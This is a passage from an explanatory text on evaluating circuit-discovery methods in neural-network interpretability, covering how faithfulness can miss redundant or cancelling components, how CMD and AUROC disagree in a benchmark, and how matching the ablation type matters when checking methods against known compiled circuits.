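Faithfulness compares outputs, and many sets of components can produce the same output. A faithful circuit can leave out a redundant component, as in the OR gate, or a pair of components whose effects cancel. If A adds 4, B adds 3 and C subtracts 3, a circuit with only A reproduces the output exactly, although the model uses all three. Extra edges are just as hard to detect when they have little effect, as in the greater-than circuit.

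A circuit can also have low faithfulness when most of its components are right. If a behaviour needs all ten of its components, a circuit with nine of them has a faithfulness of zero, even though it includes 90% of the right components. Researchers therefore need other evidence about which components belong in the circuit, such as the completeness tests from the name-completion study or an account of what each component does.

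Researchers can check the list directly against a known circuit, and in the benchmark this check sometimes disagreed with CMD. Exact edge patching had one of the best CMDs on GPT-2 small, but its AUROC on the known circuit was 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. EAP with mean ablation had a higher AUROC than EAP with matched prompts (0.78 against 0.73), although its CMDs were much worse on nearly all the language-model tasks.

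Even a compiled model doesn't have one correct circuit for every purpose. Miller and colleagues studied one that calculates what share of the preceding characters are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge is unnecessary under resample ablation, which preserves that information, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Earlier work had used the zero-ablation circuit as the reference for methods based on resample ablation, so the methods seemed to miss edges. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the type of ablation, all three methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

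Known circuits are good for exposing faults in a method, provided that the reference circuit and the method use the same ablation. Recovering a known circuit is weaker evidence that the method will work elsewhere. For instance, edge pruning recovered two compiled circuits perfectly, but most compiled programs lack the interactions found in trained models.
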